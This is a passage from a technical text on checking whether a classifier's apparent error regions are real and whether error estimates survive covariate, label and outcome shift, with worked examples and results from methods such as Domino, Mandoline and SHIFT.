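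Siegl and colleagues draw 1,000 random subsets with the same size and class balance as the subgroup, and use the share that score at least as badly as the p-value. They fix the class balance because some performance measures change with it even when the classifier does equally well. But if none of the 1,000 subsets scores as badly, the p-value is zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple testing, although the true probability could be as high as 0.3%. Adding one to both the number of subsets that score as badly and the total number of subsets before dividing prevents a p-value of zero.

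*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares both standard corrections with alpha-investing, which tests regions one after another and uses the fact that those tested first are the most likely to be real problems.

All these corrections require a count of the regions searched, including those from other distances or values of k. With clustering, this count is unclear. A method may return ten groups, but it selects them from an enormous number of possible groupings, so correcting for ten tests would be far too lenient.

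### Comparing with the worst region after shuffling

Shuffling avoids the need for a count, because it repeats the whole search on data in which no real region can exist:

1. Shuffle the right/wrong marks among the inputs, keeping the number of errors the same.
2. Run the complete search again, including any choice of k or distance, and record the error rate of the worst region.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
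4. Accept a region from the real search only if its error rate is higher than the worst rate in at least 95% of the shuffles.

The shuffles account for overlap because the neighbourhoods overlap in the same way each time. In the example, the threshold would probably lie between 8 errors, as for 80 separate groups, and 10 errors, as for 2,000 unrelated neighbourhoods. A region with a true error rate of 28% would pass a threshold of 8 errors 40% of the time, compared with 13% for a threshold of 10. The 7 errors that the search found are below both thresholds.

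Shuffling takes little computation for neighbourhood averages because the neighbours stay the same, but a clustering method that uses the classifier's errors must be rerun for every shuffle. Shuffling also requires the inputs to be interchangeable, so frames from one video have to move together, as in the test for choosing a distance. The test shows only that a region has more errors than chance would plausibly produce. The region's measured error rate is still exaggerated, and only fresh labels can correct it.

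### The remedies on a language model

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried most of these remedies on the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. Their regions are groups of questions with some property, such as a long input. Their own method, JANUS, splits the questions into two parts. In the first part, it calculates how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property. It then makes "decoys" by shuffling which questions have a property, and estimates the share of false findings above a threshold as

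(L/K) · D / max(1, R),

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of each whose difference reaches the threshold. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. It confirms a property if the difference in the second part has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

In the first test, the model had to find a code by looking through linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. The clearest was a long chain of lookups. Questions that needed one had an error rate of 65%, against 7.5% for other questions. Selection visibly affected the results, since the three largest differences in the first part all shrank in the second (from 67 to 48 points, 55 to 42, and 44 to 34), while the three smallest grew.

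Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10% found the same six properties. The rule based on the largest difference in each shuffle found only three, because it limits the chance of even one false finding. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, none of the methods confirmed anything, although SliceLine, a search tool without these checks, found groups with high error rates in both.

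To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times and counted how often each method reported at least one property:

| Test | Benjamini–Hochberg, first part only | Benjamini–Hochberg, after the second part | JANUS, first part only | JANUS, after the second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
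| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

Fresh data reduced false alarms for both methods. JANUS's 23% came from comparing 41 properties with only 100 decoys. If all the properties were unrelated to the errors, one of them would still have the largest of the 141 differences about 29% of the time by chance. When that happens, no decoy reaches the threshold, so the estimated share of false findings is zero. With 1,000 decoys, JANUS's figure fell to about 10%. The standard correction is the better default because it was safer here and found the real patterns just as well.

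The lack of findings on the benchmarks is weak evidence that the errors were scattered. The samples had 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points only 3.7% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. To be confirmed 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 36 points for the first benchmark and 46 for the second.

### Tests in which the true regions are known

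Statistical checks can show that a reported region is real, but to find out how many regions a search missed, researchers need to test the search on classifiers whose weak regions they already know.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests to evaluate Domino, their clustering method. They planted a weakness in each classifier by making a subclass rare in the training data (1% to 10% of its class), correlating the correct answer with another attribute, or mislabelling up to 30% of a subclass. They kept a case only if the classifier was clearly less accurate on the planted group. Domino identified 36% of the groups, and earlier methods identified no more than 23%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security.

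Even the 36% comes from an evaluation that favors Domino in one respect. It compares each planted group with the discovered group that matches it best, but a developer with an ordinary classifier doesn't know which discovered group that is. Most of the tests, 984 of 1,235, also used natural images.

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck so that they would know every weak region of a classifier and could also count false discoveries. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a network to detect whether a picture contains a square. It gives the wrong label to the training pictures in one to three chosen groups. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them. A method was credited with finding a group if its results together covered at least 80% of the group. Only results with at least 80% of their pictures in the group counted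 towards this coverage.

They repeated the experiment with photographs and relaxed both limits to 50%. The table gives the average share of planted groups found and, for the shapes, the share of reported groups that were false:

| Method | Found, shapes | False, shapes | Found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

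All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with the easier limits. They also found a smaller share of groups when a classifier had several, often because they merged two groups into one. Most had more trouble with groups defined by many features.

The low false discovery rates are little evidence that the methods avoid reporting chance clusters, because a network that is 99% accurate outside the planted groups makes hardly any stray errors that could form one. On photographs, where stray errors are common, Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a false discovery rate, because the networks probably also had weak regions that nobody planted.

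Later evaluations confirm that the methods miss a lot, but not which of them is best. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* ran several methods again on Domino's benchmark. It reports the share of the top ten inputs in a discovered group that belonged to the planted one:

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
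| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

PlaneSpot, the best method in SpotCheck, came last. One likely reason is that it uses the classifier's own embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this embedding did nearly 15 percentage points worse than general-purpose embeddings on natural images, though the gap was much smaller for misleading correlations. The paper that made this comparison also introduced MCSD, so MCSD's lead needs independent confirmation.

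A single method's scores also vary widely between test sets. Domino scored between 36% and 53% on its own benchmark. On the same measure, *GH-ESD* reports that it scored 100% on the pictures of land and water birds, but only 24% to 27% on NICO++, a collection where objects are correlated with their surroundings. According to *HiBug2*, the field has no standard evaluation, and researchers often build their own test data.

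*CB-SLICE* measures how uniform the discovered groups are, and acknowledges that this measure can favour many small groups over a few large ones. It describes this as useful because a small group can isolate a single cause. But luck affects measured error rates most in small groups, so these groups most need to be checked with fresh labels.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A method can return a group of real errors and still lead someone to a false belief about the classifier. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a network that recognizes objects in photographs. They showed the students groups of photographs from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random. For each group, a student saw 20 photographs and described the kind of picture they thought the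 network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The students produced 180 descriptions. Johnson and colleagues then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each one and measured the network's accuracy on them. They found enough photographs, at least 15, for 136 descriptions. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general:

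| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Some of the verdicts may be wrong, because an accuracy of about 50% on 15 photographs has a Wilson interval from roughly 27% to 73%. That adds noise to all three rows but doesn't obviously favour any of them.

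The number of photographs that fitted a student's description had almost no relation to whether the description was correct (a correlation of 0.06), although many evaluations had used this kind of coherence as a sign that a group was real. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the errors within a larger group, as in the zebra example. All 20 pictures may show broccoli on pizza, but one can't tell from them how many other such pictures the network gets right.

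Three students described each group. Among the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter, and all three differed for 30%. A developer should therefore collect several descriptions of a group and test each one on fresh labels.

Several confirmed regions can also come from a single fault. Five of the six properties that Repantis and colleagues confirmed involved long chains of lookups, which the model often stopped partway through. *HiBug2* repaired a classifier on one group and found that performance also improved on other groups that shared some of that group's attributes. Repairing one region and measuring the others again on fresh labels is therefore a practical way to find which regions share a cause.

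## Does the map hold when the mix of inputs changes?

Fresh labels can confirm that an error region is real, but only for inputs like those in the evaluation set. Once a classifier is in use, some kinds of input often become more common and others rarer. This is called covariate shift if the correct answer for each input stays the same. An error map can still give the right overall error rate under covariate shift if its regions are narrow enough and cover the new inputs.

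### Reweighting the regions

Suppose a map divides the inputs into regions A₁, A₂ and so on, and region Aⱼ holds a share p′ⱼ of the new inputs. The new overall error rate is

e′ = Σⱼ p′ⱼ · r′(Aⱼ),

where r′(Aⱼ) is the error rate in the region under the new mix. At a single point x, the local error rate depends only on the classifier and the correct answer, so covariate shift leaves r(x) unchanged. If r(x) varies by at most 2 percentage points within a region, its averages over the old and the new inputs can't differ by more than 2 points. In a narrow enough region, the old rate r(Aⱼ) therefore still applies, and

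e′ ≈ Σⱼ p′ⱼ · r(Aⱼ).

The developer finds the new shares by counting how many new inputs fall in each region. This requires no new labels, but it works only for regions the developer can recognize without knowing the correct answer.

Take an invented classifier that identifies vehicles in photographs from a road camera. The developer labelled 2,000 photographs in summer and wants to know the error rate in winter, when more vehicles pass in the dark:

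| Region | Labelled photographs | Errors | Error rate | Share in summer | Share in winter | Winter share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,400 | 42 | 3% | 70% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Dusk | 500 | 60 | 12% | 25% | 35% | 4.2% |
| Night | 100 | 58 | 58% | 5% | 25% | 14.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 19.9% |

The overall error rate rises from 8% to 19.9%, although the classifier is no worse at any one kind of photograph.

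The winter figure is less precise than the summer one, with a standard error of about 1.3 points compared with 0.5. Most of the uncertainty in the winter figure comes from the 100 night photographs. Labelling another 100 night photographs would reduce its standard error to about 1.0 point, while labelling another 100 day photographs would hardly change it.

Weighting each labelled photograph by its region's winter share divided by that region's summer share gives the same result. The weights are 0.57 for day, 1.4 for dusk and 5 for night, and the weighted error rate is again 19.9%. Statisticians call this importance weighting. In principle, every input could have its own weight, the density of new inputs at that point divided by the density of old ones. But these densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many attributes, and a few labelled inputs can end up with very large weights.

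Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, avoid this by basing the weights only on slicing functions, which are yes-or-no rules that a person writes to capture how the inputs may have changed. For example, a rule might check whether a film review contains the word "not". Ten rules already allow 1,024 combinations of answers, many of which will have no labelled input, so the method doesn't weight each combination separately. It fits weights of the form

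w(x) = c · exp(Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ(x)),

where gᵢ(x) is 1 if x belongs to slice i and −1 otherwise, and c makes the weights average 1. The full formula adds terms for pairs of related slices and can correct for rules that are sometimes wrong. One half of the labelled inputs serves to fit the numbers δᵢ, and the other half to estimate accuracy.

The table shows how far the estimated accuracy was from the true accuracy on the new inputs, in percentage points. In the column for all features, the weights come from a logistic regression that learns to tell old inputs from new ones:

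| Change | Slices | No weights | Weights from all features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits: blurry share rises from 1% to 30% | Blurry or not | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments: new mix of identity groups | Eight identity labels | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs: one genre to many | Classifier's answer and entropy | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Chen and colleagues created the shift in the portraits and the comments by changing the shares of the slices themselves, so these tests show that the method works when the slices capture the whole change. The sentence pairs are a harder test because they come from a different collection and nobody knows everything that changed. The largest error across eight classifiers on the sentence pairs was 5.9 points with Mandoline and 15.6 points without weights.

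*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) later used the same principle. It learns an embedding from labelled data, estimates the density ratio there, and trains a new classifier using the ratios as weights. An embedding has fewer dimensions than the raw inputs, which should make the weights more stable. But if the embedding maps two kinds of input to the same place, the weights can't distinguish them.

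*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) pools labelled and unlabelled inputs and weights each labelled one by

q(x) = P(unlabelled | x) / P(labelled | x).

If the developer adds 2,000 unlabelled winter photographs to the 2,000 summer ones, 500 of the 600 night photographs are unlabelled, so q is again 5. The method also uses a second model's predicted answers, which are available for every input. It calculates the error rate against these answers for the new mix and for the weighted labelled inputs, subtracts the second rate from the first, multiplies the difference by ω and adds the result to the original estimate. If the rates are 18% for the new mix and 20% for the weighted labelled inputs, and ω is 0.8, the estimate falls from 19.9% to 18.3%. The correction removes some of the noise that arises when the labelled sample happens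 to contain unusually hard inputs.

### When the mix changes inside a region

The reweighted estimate can be wrong if a region is so coarse that it combines inputs with different error rates. Suppose 400 of the 500 dusk photographs show a dry road, with 20 errors (5%), and 100 show a wet road, with 40 errors (40%). If half of the dusk photographs in winter show a wet road, the error rate at dusk is 22.5% instead of 12%, and the overall rate is 23.6% instead of 19.9%. We can't detect this change from the regions' shares, because dusk still accounts for 35% of the winter photographs.

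Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on this kind of mistake. In the example, the share of wet roads at dusk rises by 30 points and the share of dry roads falls by 30. Adding the two changes and multiplying by the winter share of dusk photographs gives a limit of 21 points (0.6 × 0.35), compared with an actual mistake of 3.7. The limit is loose, since even an error rate of 0% on dry roads and 100% on wet ones would cause a mistake of only 10.5 points. Nobody can calculate the limit for a difference that nobody has thought of.

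They also report a real case in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In some pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first, as in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". In the old data, the second sentence failed to follow in only 1.7% of such pairs, so a classifier could do well by relying on shared words. In the new data, every pair was of this type, and the second sentence failed to follow in half of them. With shared words as the only slice, the estimated accuracy was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, word order, sentence structure and the classifier's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points.

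Adding another slice reduced the estimate's error to 0.6 points. The slice came from a language model trained to tell old pairs from new ones, which it did perfectly. But Chen and colleagues had added 1% of the new collection to the labelled data, and the model picked out exactly those pairs. The estimate was therefore this accurate mainly because it used a small labelled sample of the new inputs.

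A developer can check for a change inside a region by training a small classifier to tell the region's old inputs from its new ones. If the small classifier does no better than chance on inputs held out from its training, the developer has no evidence that the mix inside the region has changed. If it does better, the difference it found may still be unrelated to the errors, so the developer can then split the region along that difference and compare the error rates of the parts. Splitting makes each rate noisier because it leaves fewer labels per part, such as only 100 for wet roads at dusk.

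### Inputs beyond the labelled data

Reweighting can't help with a kind of input that the labelled data lack. Suppose 10% of the winter photographs show snow and lie outside every labelled region, while the rest keep the proportions in the table. The covered 90% contribute 0.9 × 19.9% = 17.9% to the overall error rate. The snow photographs could add anything from 0 percentage points, if the classifier gets them all right, to 10, if it gets them all wrong. The developer can only say that the overall error rate is between 17.9% and 27.9%. In general, the range is as wide as the share of inputs outside the labelled regions.

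Importance weighting doesn't show this gap, because it gives weights only to labelled inputs. If those weights add up to 1, the estimate is still 19.9%, as if the snow photographs were like the others. So the developer has to measure the uncovered share separately, for example with a distance limit such as Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability.

The size of the gap also depends on how the developer compares inputs. If a new camera prints the date in a corner, every new photograph may seem to lie outside the old data, although the date does not affect the classifier's answers. Chen and colleagues simulated an irrelevant attribute that all new inputs had and few old ones did. Weights based on all attributes became very inaccurate as this attribute grew rarer in the old data. Mandoline's weights did not depend on it because no slice referred to it.

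The range would be narrower if the error rate could change only slowly with distance. Suppose the error rate near a point, averaged over a small neighbourhood, changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then an input x at distance D from a place x₀ with a known rate satisfies

r(x₀) − L·D ≤ r(x) ≤ r(x₀) + L·D.

If L is 0.1 and the snow photographs lie at distance 2 from dusk photographs, which have an error rate of 12%, the error rate on the snow photographs is at most 32%. The overall rate is then between 17.9% and 21.1%. If L is 0.5, the error rate on the snow photographs could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the bound does not narrow the range for the overall rate.

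The labelled data can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound. If the dusk and night regions are 5 units apart, the difference of 46 points between their error rates implies that L is at least 0.092. But the error rate could change more steeply between the dusk photographs and the snow photographs. Maps with error rates of 12% and 100% in snow fit the labelled photographs equally well. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) makes the related point that no efficient method can estimate an average under covariate shift in every case without conditions on either the unknown function or the densities of the inputs.

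A few labels are more useful here than an assumption about L. If the developer labels 50 random snow photographs and finds 10 errors, the Wilson interval for the error rate on snow photographs is 11% to 33%. Ignoring uncertainty in the other regions, the overall error rate is then between about 19.0% and 21.2%, a range of about 2 points, down from 10 without the labels.

### Averaging over the neighbours of new inputs

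A developer can also avoid fixed regions altogether by estimating the local error rate at each new input and averaging the results:

ê′ = (1/M) · Σ r̂(x′ₘ), summed over the M new inputs.

This amounts to weighting each labelled input by how often it is a neighbour of a new input. Loog proposed such weights in 2012 for training models under covariate shift, and recommended using only the nearest neighbour (k = 1). A single neighbour gives a very noisy estimate for one input, but the noise mostly averages out over many new inputs if they have different neighbours.

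Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, study when this works for predictions at places on a map, such as air temperatures in certain cities. They ask whether an estimate converges to the true error at those places as labelled places fill the whole area more and more densely. They prove that the ordinary held-out error can fail this test, because it averages over the labelled places regardless of where the predictions are needed. If most weather stations are in the countryside, for example, adding more rural stations won't reveal the error in cities. The estimate with k = 1 can also fail, because when predictions are needed at only one place, it always rests on a single noisy observation.

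Any rule that sets k from the number of labelled places alone can fail in one of these ways. Burt and colleagues therefore choose k from the positions of the labelled and new places. With probability 1 − δ, the mistake in the estimate is at most

L·ρₖ + Δ · √(½ ln(2/δ)) · ‖w‖.

Here ρₖ is the largest distance from any new place to its k-th nearest labelled place, and Δ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for right and wrong answers. ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/√k if there is only one new place. Take one such place, with L = 0.1 and δ = 5%:

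| Neighbours (k) | Distance to the k-th | Limit on blurring | Limit on noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 2.5 points | 27.2 points | 29.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 10 points | 6.8 points | 16.8 points |
| 1,600 | 2 | 20 points | 3.4 points | 23.4 points |

Of these three values, k = 400 gives the smallest sum. But when L is unknown, as it usually is, Burt and colleagues set it to 1, which would favour k = 25 here. They prove that their estimate still converges as the labelled places become denser, but with a fixed set of labels, the choice of k depends on the units of distance. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies every distance by 1,000 and pushes the method towards very few neighbours.

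Their tests on real data, all with numerical predictions, fit the theory. They trained a model of flat prices on sales outside London and used it to predict prices in London. About 40% of the validation sales were in London. The held-out error was much too low, while both neighbour estimates were reasonably accurate. For wind speed at a single airport, the held-out error was biased and the estimate with k = 1 was noisy, but the adaptive estimate had neither problem. For temperatures in five large American cities, using partly simulated data, the held-out error was slightly better than the adaptive estimate. Weighting by neighbours therefore adds noise that is worthwhile only if the error differs enough between places.

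Burt and colleagues state that their test doesn't cover predictions far from the labelled places. They also work with distances on a map, which has only two dimensions, so the blurring is easier to reduce than in most embeddings.

Two later papers extend the theory for this kind of estimate. *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching* (2025) examines how fast the estimate converges and how biased it is near the edge of the data, where the neighbours lie mostly on one side. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) covers inputs with unbounded range.

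### Counting distant inputs as errors

A more cautious way to handle uncovered inputs is to assume that the classifier gets them all wrong. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) adds this assumption to an existing method that estimates the error rate from the classifier's confidence. That method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar validation inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs. If the classifier is wrong on 8% of them, 8% fall below the threshold. If 15% of the new inputs fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 15%.

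Their rule also measures an input's average distance to its 25 nearest training inputs in the classifier's embedding. It counts an answer as wrong if this distance is greater than that of 99% of the familiar validation inputs, regardless of the classifier's confidence. In the road-camera example, treating all snow photographs as errors gives the upper end of the range, 27.9%.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested the rule on 13 image tasks. The table gives the average mistake in the estimated accuracy for some of them, in percentage points, using a separate distance threshold for each class:

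| Change | Confidence alone | Confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches (ImageNet) | 6.05 | 3.28 |
| Tissue slides with different staining | 6.86 | 4.71 |
| Digits to house numbers | 49.52 | 15.96 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 45.98 | 26.21 |
| Animals photographed at new locations | 7.15 | 9.13 |

Across all tasks, the median improvement was 30%. Confidence alone tends to overestimate accuracy after a natural change of inputs, so any rule that counts more answers as wrong would help somewhat. With the animals, the rule made the estimate worse because some species were missing from the validation data, which led to poor thresholds. The rule can also count too many answers as wrong after a very large change, when a classifier is still right about many distant inputs. Roschewitz and Glocker regard PACS as such a case and argue that a false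 alarm is better than false confidence. The rule is therefore more suitable for deciding when to check a classifier than for estimating its error rate.

Distance between whole collections is no better guide to the error rate. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, altered the CIFAR-10 test images and measured how far each altered collection was from the training data in the network's embedding. Two collections were almost equally far away, at 223.36 and 224.04, but the network was right on 61% of the images in one and 47% in the other. The separation between the network's predicted classes in the embedding was a better guide to accuracy, but a developer needs labelled examples from collections altered in other ways to convert it into an error rate.

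### Do thresholds carry over to new domains?

A system can decline to classify doubtful inputs instead of counting them as errors. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested whether accuracy on the accepted inputs is then as high as on familiar data. They used six collections of images, each containing several domains, such as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained classifiers on all domains but one, set a score threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and applied it to the remaining domain. This gave 32 tasks, on which they compared nine classifiers and nine scores.

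The table compares a distance to nearest training inputs with the classifier's confidence. "Difference" is accuracy on accepted new inputs minus accuracy on all familiar inputs, in percentage points. All figures are medians:

| Collection | Distance: difference | Distance: accepted | Confidence: difference | Confidence: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four picture styles) | 0 | 66% | −4 | 84% |
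| SVIRO (car interiors) | 0 | 28% | 0 | 60% |
| DomainNet (six picture styles) | −6 | 85% | −8 | 94% |
| TerraIncognita (wild animals) | −8 | 37% | −38 | 85% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | −9 | 87% | −10 | 93% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | −13 | 82% | −12 | 84% |

The thresholds kept the usual accuracy on PACS and SVIRO, though the distance rule rejected a third of the inputs in one and nearly three quarters in the other. They failed to do so on the other four collections. Some tasks also had much worse results than the medians. In the least successful DomainNet tasks, accuracy was about 50 points below the usual level, even though the distance rule nearly always accepted at least 70% of the inputs. Many new inputs must therefore have been close to the training data and still misclassified.

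On TerraIncognita, using distance to reject inputs raised accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for confidence, but the distance rule also rejected far more inputs. Distance had a much smaller advantage in the tests of CANARY, where adding it to confidence improved the ranking of errors only slightly.

Müller and colleagues then tried a stricter threshold. They used familiar data to estimate the probability of an error at each value of a score, and accepted an input only if this probability was no higher than the classifier's error rate on that data. With ViM, a score based on the embedding, accuracy reached its level on familiar data in most cases, but the system accepted few inputs and still fell short in some domains. With a score based on the classifier's raw outputs, the system accepted more inputs but fell short more often.

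This kind of failure can happen even if the correct answers don't change. All inputs with the same score form one very coarse region. In the familiar domains, it might contain mostly clear photographs at a moderate distance, and in the new domain mostly dark photographs at the same distance. The error rate at that score then changes, although the local error rate at each point stays the same.

New domains can also contain classes that a classifier never learned. Müller and colleagues added images from such classes until they made up a quarter of the test set. Scores based on the embedding rejected these images more reliably than scores based on the classifier's outputs.

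### Using text to look for missing regions

*Domino* and other slice discovery methods search for error regions, but they can find a group only if the labelled data contain it. The error estimates have the same limitation. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) ran *Domino* on data from the same source as the training images, and it missed the errors that appeared when the inputs changed.

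They suggest describing the missing inputs in words. Their method, DrML, works for classifiers trained on an embedding shared by pictures and text, such as CLIP's:

1. List attributes that might matter, such as shapes and colours.
2. Combine them into descriptions, such as "a photo of a pink triangle".
3. Give the embedding of each description to the classifier in place of a picture's embedding.
4. Average the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class over several wordings, and look for descriptions with a low average.

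This can work because the embeddings of a picture and its caption differ by roughly the same amount in the same direction for every pair. Subtracting the average picture embedding from pictures and the average text embedding from descriptions largely removes this difference. In a test with 80 kinds of object, a simple classifier gave the same answer for a picture and its caption 98% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach in this test because most objects are absent from most pictures, and even an untrained classifier gave matching answers 86% of the time. The trained classifier's F1 score was 0.68 on pictures and 0.62 on captions.

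For one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier of shapes only on orange triangles and green squares, so it could learn to rely on colour. They then compared the accuracy predicted from text with the accuracy on real pictures:

| Group | Predicted from text | Measured on pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | 99.5% |

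The method found both serious weaknesses, although the training data contained no green triangles or orange squares. It also wrongly flagged pink triangles, nearly all of which the classifier got right. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles among the errors the method correctly identified because the training data contained none. The correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.79 across the groups in this test, 0.68 for pictures of land and water birds, and 0.72 for faces. Text is therefore better for deciding which groups to examine than for estimating their error rates.

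The method can miss weaknesses that are hard to put into words, such as texture or the angle of an object. It also depends on the shared embedding representing unfamiliar inputs correctly. Testing the classifier on a few real pictures can resolve many doubtful cases. If it is right on all of 20 pink triangles, the Wilson interval for its error rate reaches only 16%, far below the 50% predicted from the text.

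## Does the map hold when the correct answers change?

Reweighting an error map for a new mix of inputs works only if the local error rate r(x) stays the same. Outcome shift, where the correct answers change, can change r(x). Suppose a classifier answers "no" at x, and the probability that the correct answer there is "yes" rises from 10% to 40%. Then r(x) rises from 10% to 40%, although the classifier and the inputs are the same.

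### Identical inputs, different answers

Suppose doctors diagnose a condition when a blood marker is 50 or higher, and a classifier has learned this from past records. A new guideline lowers the cutoff to 45. About 8% of patients have a value from 45 up to 50. The classifier was wrong on 3% of these patients when none of them counted as having the condition, so it is wrong on 97% of them now that they all do. If its error rate on everyone else stays at 3%, its overall error rate rises from 3% to 10.5%.

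Suppose two hospitals have identical patient records, but only one adopts the guideline. The classifier gives the same answers with the same confidence scores in both, and the distances to stored inputs are also the same. Any method that uses only this information must therefore produce the same error map for both. The true error rates for these patients are 3% in one hospital and 97% in the other, so the map's rate is wrong by at least 47 percentage points in at least one of them. Collecting more unlabelled records doesn't help. In general, if the true rates in two such deployments are r₁ and r₂, the larger of the two mistakes is at least |r₁ − r₂|/2.

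New kinds of fraud cause the same problem. Suppose one in a thousand small supermarket payments is fraudulent, and a classifier approves them all. A gang then starts making payments of the same size in the same shops with stolen cards, until one payment in fifty is fraudulent. The classifier's error rate on these payments rises from 0.1% to 2%. The number of payments rises by about 2%, but a busy week could cause the same increase.

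Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, note that nobody can reliably estimate accuracy without new labels if every kind of change is possible. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems to the same effect. An assumption that excludes one of the two hospitals makes the estimate possible. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions. Under label shift, some classes become more common but the inputs within each class look the same as before.

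Under label shift, unlabelled inputs can reveal a change in the correct answers. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients who have flu and 5% of those who don't. If the share it flags rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, the share of patients with flu must have risen from 10% to 30%, and the same symptoms now indicate flu more often. But if a new strain causes different symptoms, this calculation gives the wrong answer, and the error can't be detected from the flagged share alone.

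### Testing whether any subgroup has lost too much

With labels from both the old and the new setting, a developer can measure the change directly. Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT, a set of statistical tests that look for a subgroup with an unacceptable loss of accuracy and then for the variables behind it. For a subgroup A, they split the change in the error rate into two parts:

r′(A) − r(A) = E′[r′(X) − r(X) | A] + (E′[r(X) | A] − E[r(X) | A]).

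Here r′ is the new local error rate, E is the average over the old inputs, and E′ is the average over the new ones. The first part is the effect of outcome shift, and the second is the effect of the change in the mix of inputs within the subgroup.

In an invented subgroup of patients, half are under 70. The error rate is 10% for the younger half and 20% for the older half, so 15% overall. In a new hospital, a fifth of the subgroup are under 70, and the error rates are 12% and 30%, which gives 26.4% overall. With the new age mix and the old error rates, the overall rate would be 18%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 3 of the 11.4 added percentage points, and outcome shift for the other 8.4.

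The test for outcome shift has three steps:

1. A person who knows the subject sets the smallest subgroup that matters, such as 5% of inputs, and the largest acceptable loss τ, such as 5 points.
2. With one part of the labelled data, SHIFT fits models of r and r′. The candidate subgroup consists of all inputs for which the estimated increase is larger than τ.
3. With the rest of the data, SHIFT tests whether the error rate in that subgroup really rose by more than τ.

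The test for covariate shift is similar, but its search also uses estimates of how much more common each input has become. Splitting the data prevents a chance cluster from passing, just as fresh labels do. The tests need less data than a search for every subgroup that has lost too much, because they only have to show that one exists.

If a test finds a subgroup, a second stage looks for the cause. For outcome shift, SHIFT takes one variable or a small set of variables and assumes that the new probability of the outcome depends only on them and the old probability. It then tests whether this assumption explains the loss in every sufficiently large subgroup. If the test doesn't reject the explanation, SHIFT lists the variables as possible causes. With enough data, the list omits the true cause at most 5% of the time, provided that cause was among the candidates. With a small data set, the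 test rarely rejects any explanation, so the list can also include variables unrelated to the loss.

A change that affects only a small group can go undetected even with thousands of labels. In simulations with 8,000 labelled inputs from each setting, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to one subgroup in 56% of runs, while the better of two standard tests detected it in 26%. SHIFT detected a covariate shift confined to one subgroup in 94% of runs.

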